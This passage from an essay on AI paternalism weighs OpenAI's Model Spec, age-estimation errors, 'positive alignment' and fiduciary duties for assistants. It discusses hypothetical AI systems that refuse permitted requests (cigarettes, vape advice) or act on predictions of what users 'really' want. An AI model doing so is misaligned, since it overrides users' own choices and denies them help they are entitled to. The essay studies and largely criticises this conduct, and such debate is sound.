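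Whether a machine can demean someone depends on what makes paternalism demeaning. If it is the loss of social status that worried Turner, a phone that refuses a man cigarettes in his own kitchen doesn't demean him, because there is no queue watching and the phone has no social position from which to look down on him. Many people would rather confess a bad habit to a machine for this reason. The stigma returns if an employer or insurer gets the score.

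A machine without social standing also can't be the smoker's superior in the kind of hierarchy Kolodny objects to, even if it judges everything better than he does. But its owners can be, because they decide what it refuses and he can't refuse them anything in return. The machine's impartial manner may make this harder to notice.

The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold consider future machines that are ethically as well as intellectually superior to us. They think safety may require such machines, because humans treat one another so badly. But they ask whether we want "a life in a well-curated moral zoo", with fences so well placed that we don't notice them. Their examples mostly concern wrongs to others, such as favouring one's own tribe, and losing the freedom to commit those may be progress. The zoo is a better image of paternalism, because the keepers may know exactly what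 each animal needs without having asked the animals.

### What the developers have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document setting out how the company wants its models to behave, stated the aim of maximising users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow instructions in a fixed order of priority because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

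The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec addresses paternalism directly, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. According to the passage, a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in situations they didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines their agency and risks paternalism. OpenAI therefore wants its models to consider how a user might feel after reflection, and to raise the matter when appropriate. For example, a model may point out that someone might regret an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

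This gives the user more say than the office worker gave the furious colleague whose phone they hid overnight. It also rules out acting on a system's predictions of people's considered choices, which would be the simplest way to use such a system.

Several of OpenAI's examples show how it wants models to use what they know about a person. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), when someone compares job offers, the model may use a preference they mentioned earlier, such as regular hours, if it states the assumption and lets them correct it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check and order it if they confirm the exception. If they want cupcakes for their child's class,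 the model should order them without checking.

Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than OpenAI's rule allows, and this seems fair. Under that rule, Odysseus's crew would untie him from the mast as soon as he confirmed that he wanted it. A user might prefer a 24-hour delay, like the one the smoker could agree on with his friend. The instruction to wait a day is still the user's own, and refusing to honour it isn't obviously more respectful than honouring it.

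OpenAI also sets limits on the user's freedom. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) opens by stating that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and changed the document where some of them disagreed with it. OpenAI decided which changes to adopt, so this was a consultation rather than an equal vote. The document is also a statement of aims, and the company says its current models don't yet fully live up to it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

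Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a "constitution" for them. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. This difference matters for paternalism because a developer that relies on a model's character leaves more of the weighing of welfare against autonomy to the model. Users can more easily predict a rule for when to ask and when to obey, but a model with good judgment might distinguish someone's third fondant in a week from the first.

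### Guessing who is a child

Nearly everyone accepts some paternalism towards children, but a company that deals with its users only online may not know which of them are children. Infobae notes that OpenAI added guidance on teenagers to its Model Spec in August 2026. Such guidance is of little use unless the company can tell which users are teenagers.

Suppose a company estimates users' ages from their behaviour and restricts any account that seems to belong to someone under 18. Out of 1,000 users, 100 are under 18. The system flags 90 of them, but also flags 45 of the 900 adults. A third of the restricted accounts therefore belong to adults, even though the system is right about 94.5 per cent of users.

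The company can lift the restriction for adults who prove their age. The interference is then brief, but these adults have to hand over a document or a photograph to remove a restriction that should never have applied to them, and some will not have the document or will not trust the company with it. This remedy also corrects only one kind of error, because the ten children whom the system took for adults have no reason to complain, as the 45 adults do. A company that adjusted its system in response to complaints would gradually make it more lenient and might never hear about the children it missed.

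This kind of intervention needs the epistemic superiority premise only for the claim that the company knows better than the user what is suitable for people of a given age. It needs no theory of what is good for a particular user. Users know their own age, but the company estimates it because some 15-year-olds would lie. In Estlund's terms, the system estimates whether someone falls below the threshold of competence, and an adult whom it misclassifies loses a right even though no competence gap justifies the loss.

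### Flourishing and loyalty

Some researchers, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, want developers to do more than avoid harm. Their paper, *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), compares current safety work to psychology when it studied mainly illness. It argues that AI systems should actively support human flourishing, including health, meaning, character and close relationships.

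Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that this could turn into paternalism if a system has hidden values and pushes everyone towards them. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. One person might choose an assistant that only follows instructions, and another might choose one that encourages her to phone her sister instead of opening the feed.

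The distinction is sound, but it depends heavily on the moment of authorisation. If a company turns the guidance on for everyone and lets them turn it off, most people will probably leave it on out of inertia, which is poor evidence of consent. Nora also needs to be able to withdraw her consent, and the system will have to tell a change of mind from a lapse, as the smoker's friend did. Laukkonen and colleagues propose that many institutions and communities, not one, should oversee such systems. This would also give people somewhere else to go, in which case Steingrüber and Baum think a refusal isn't coercive.

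A second proposal borrows from the law. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers often have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' best interests and not exploit their clients' dependence on them. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational AI should meet the same standard, and that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy it, since a tool can't have duties. If payday lenders funded the company behind an assistant, the assistant would have to disclose this when it recommended a small-business loan. Companies would also not be allowed to keep users talking at the expense of their mental health.

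Erickson considers the objection that a loyal assistant would become bossy, for example by refusing to name the best vape because vaping is bad for the person asking. Erickson thinks the assistant should warn the person and still give the information, but refuse requests that are illegal or highly unethical. Where to draw the line may depend on how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it affects anyone else.

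Loyalty protects people from exploitation more than from paternalism. The doctor who kept a diagnosis from a patient may have been loyal and had nothing to gain from the silence. So a fiduciary duty would make it safer to rely on a system that knows better, but it would not entitle the system to overrule anyone. Erickson's assistant also needs something like a lawyer's duty to take instructions. A lawyer who thinks a client should accept a settlement can argue for it, but if the client refuses, the lawyer has to pass on the refusal or stop acting for them. Under a similar duty, the shopping assistant could show the smoker its forecast and then either order the packet or tell him plainly that he will have to buy it elsewhere.
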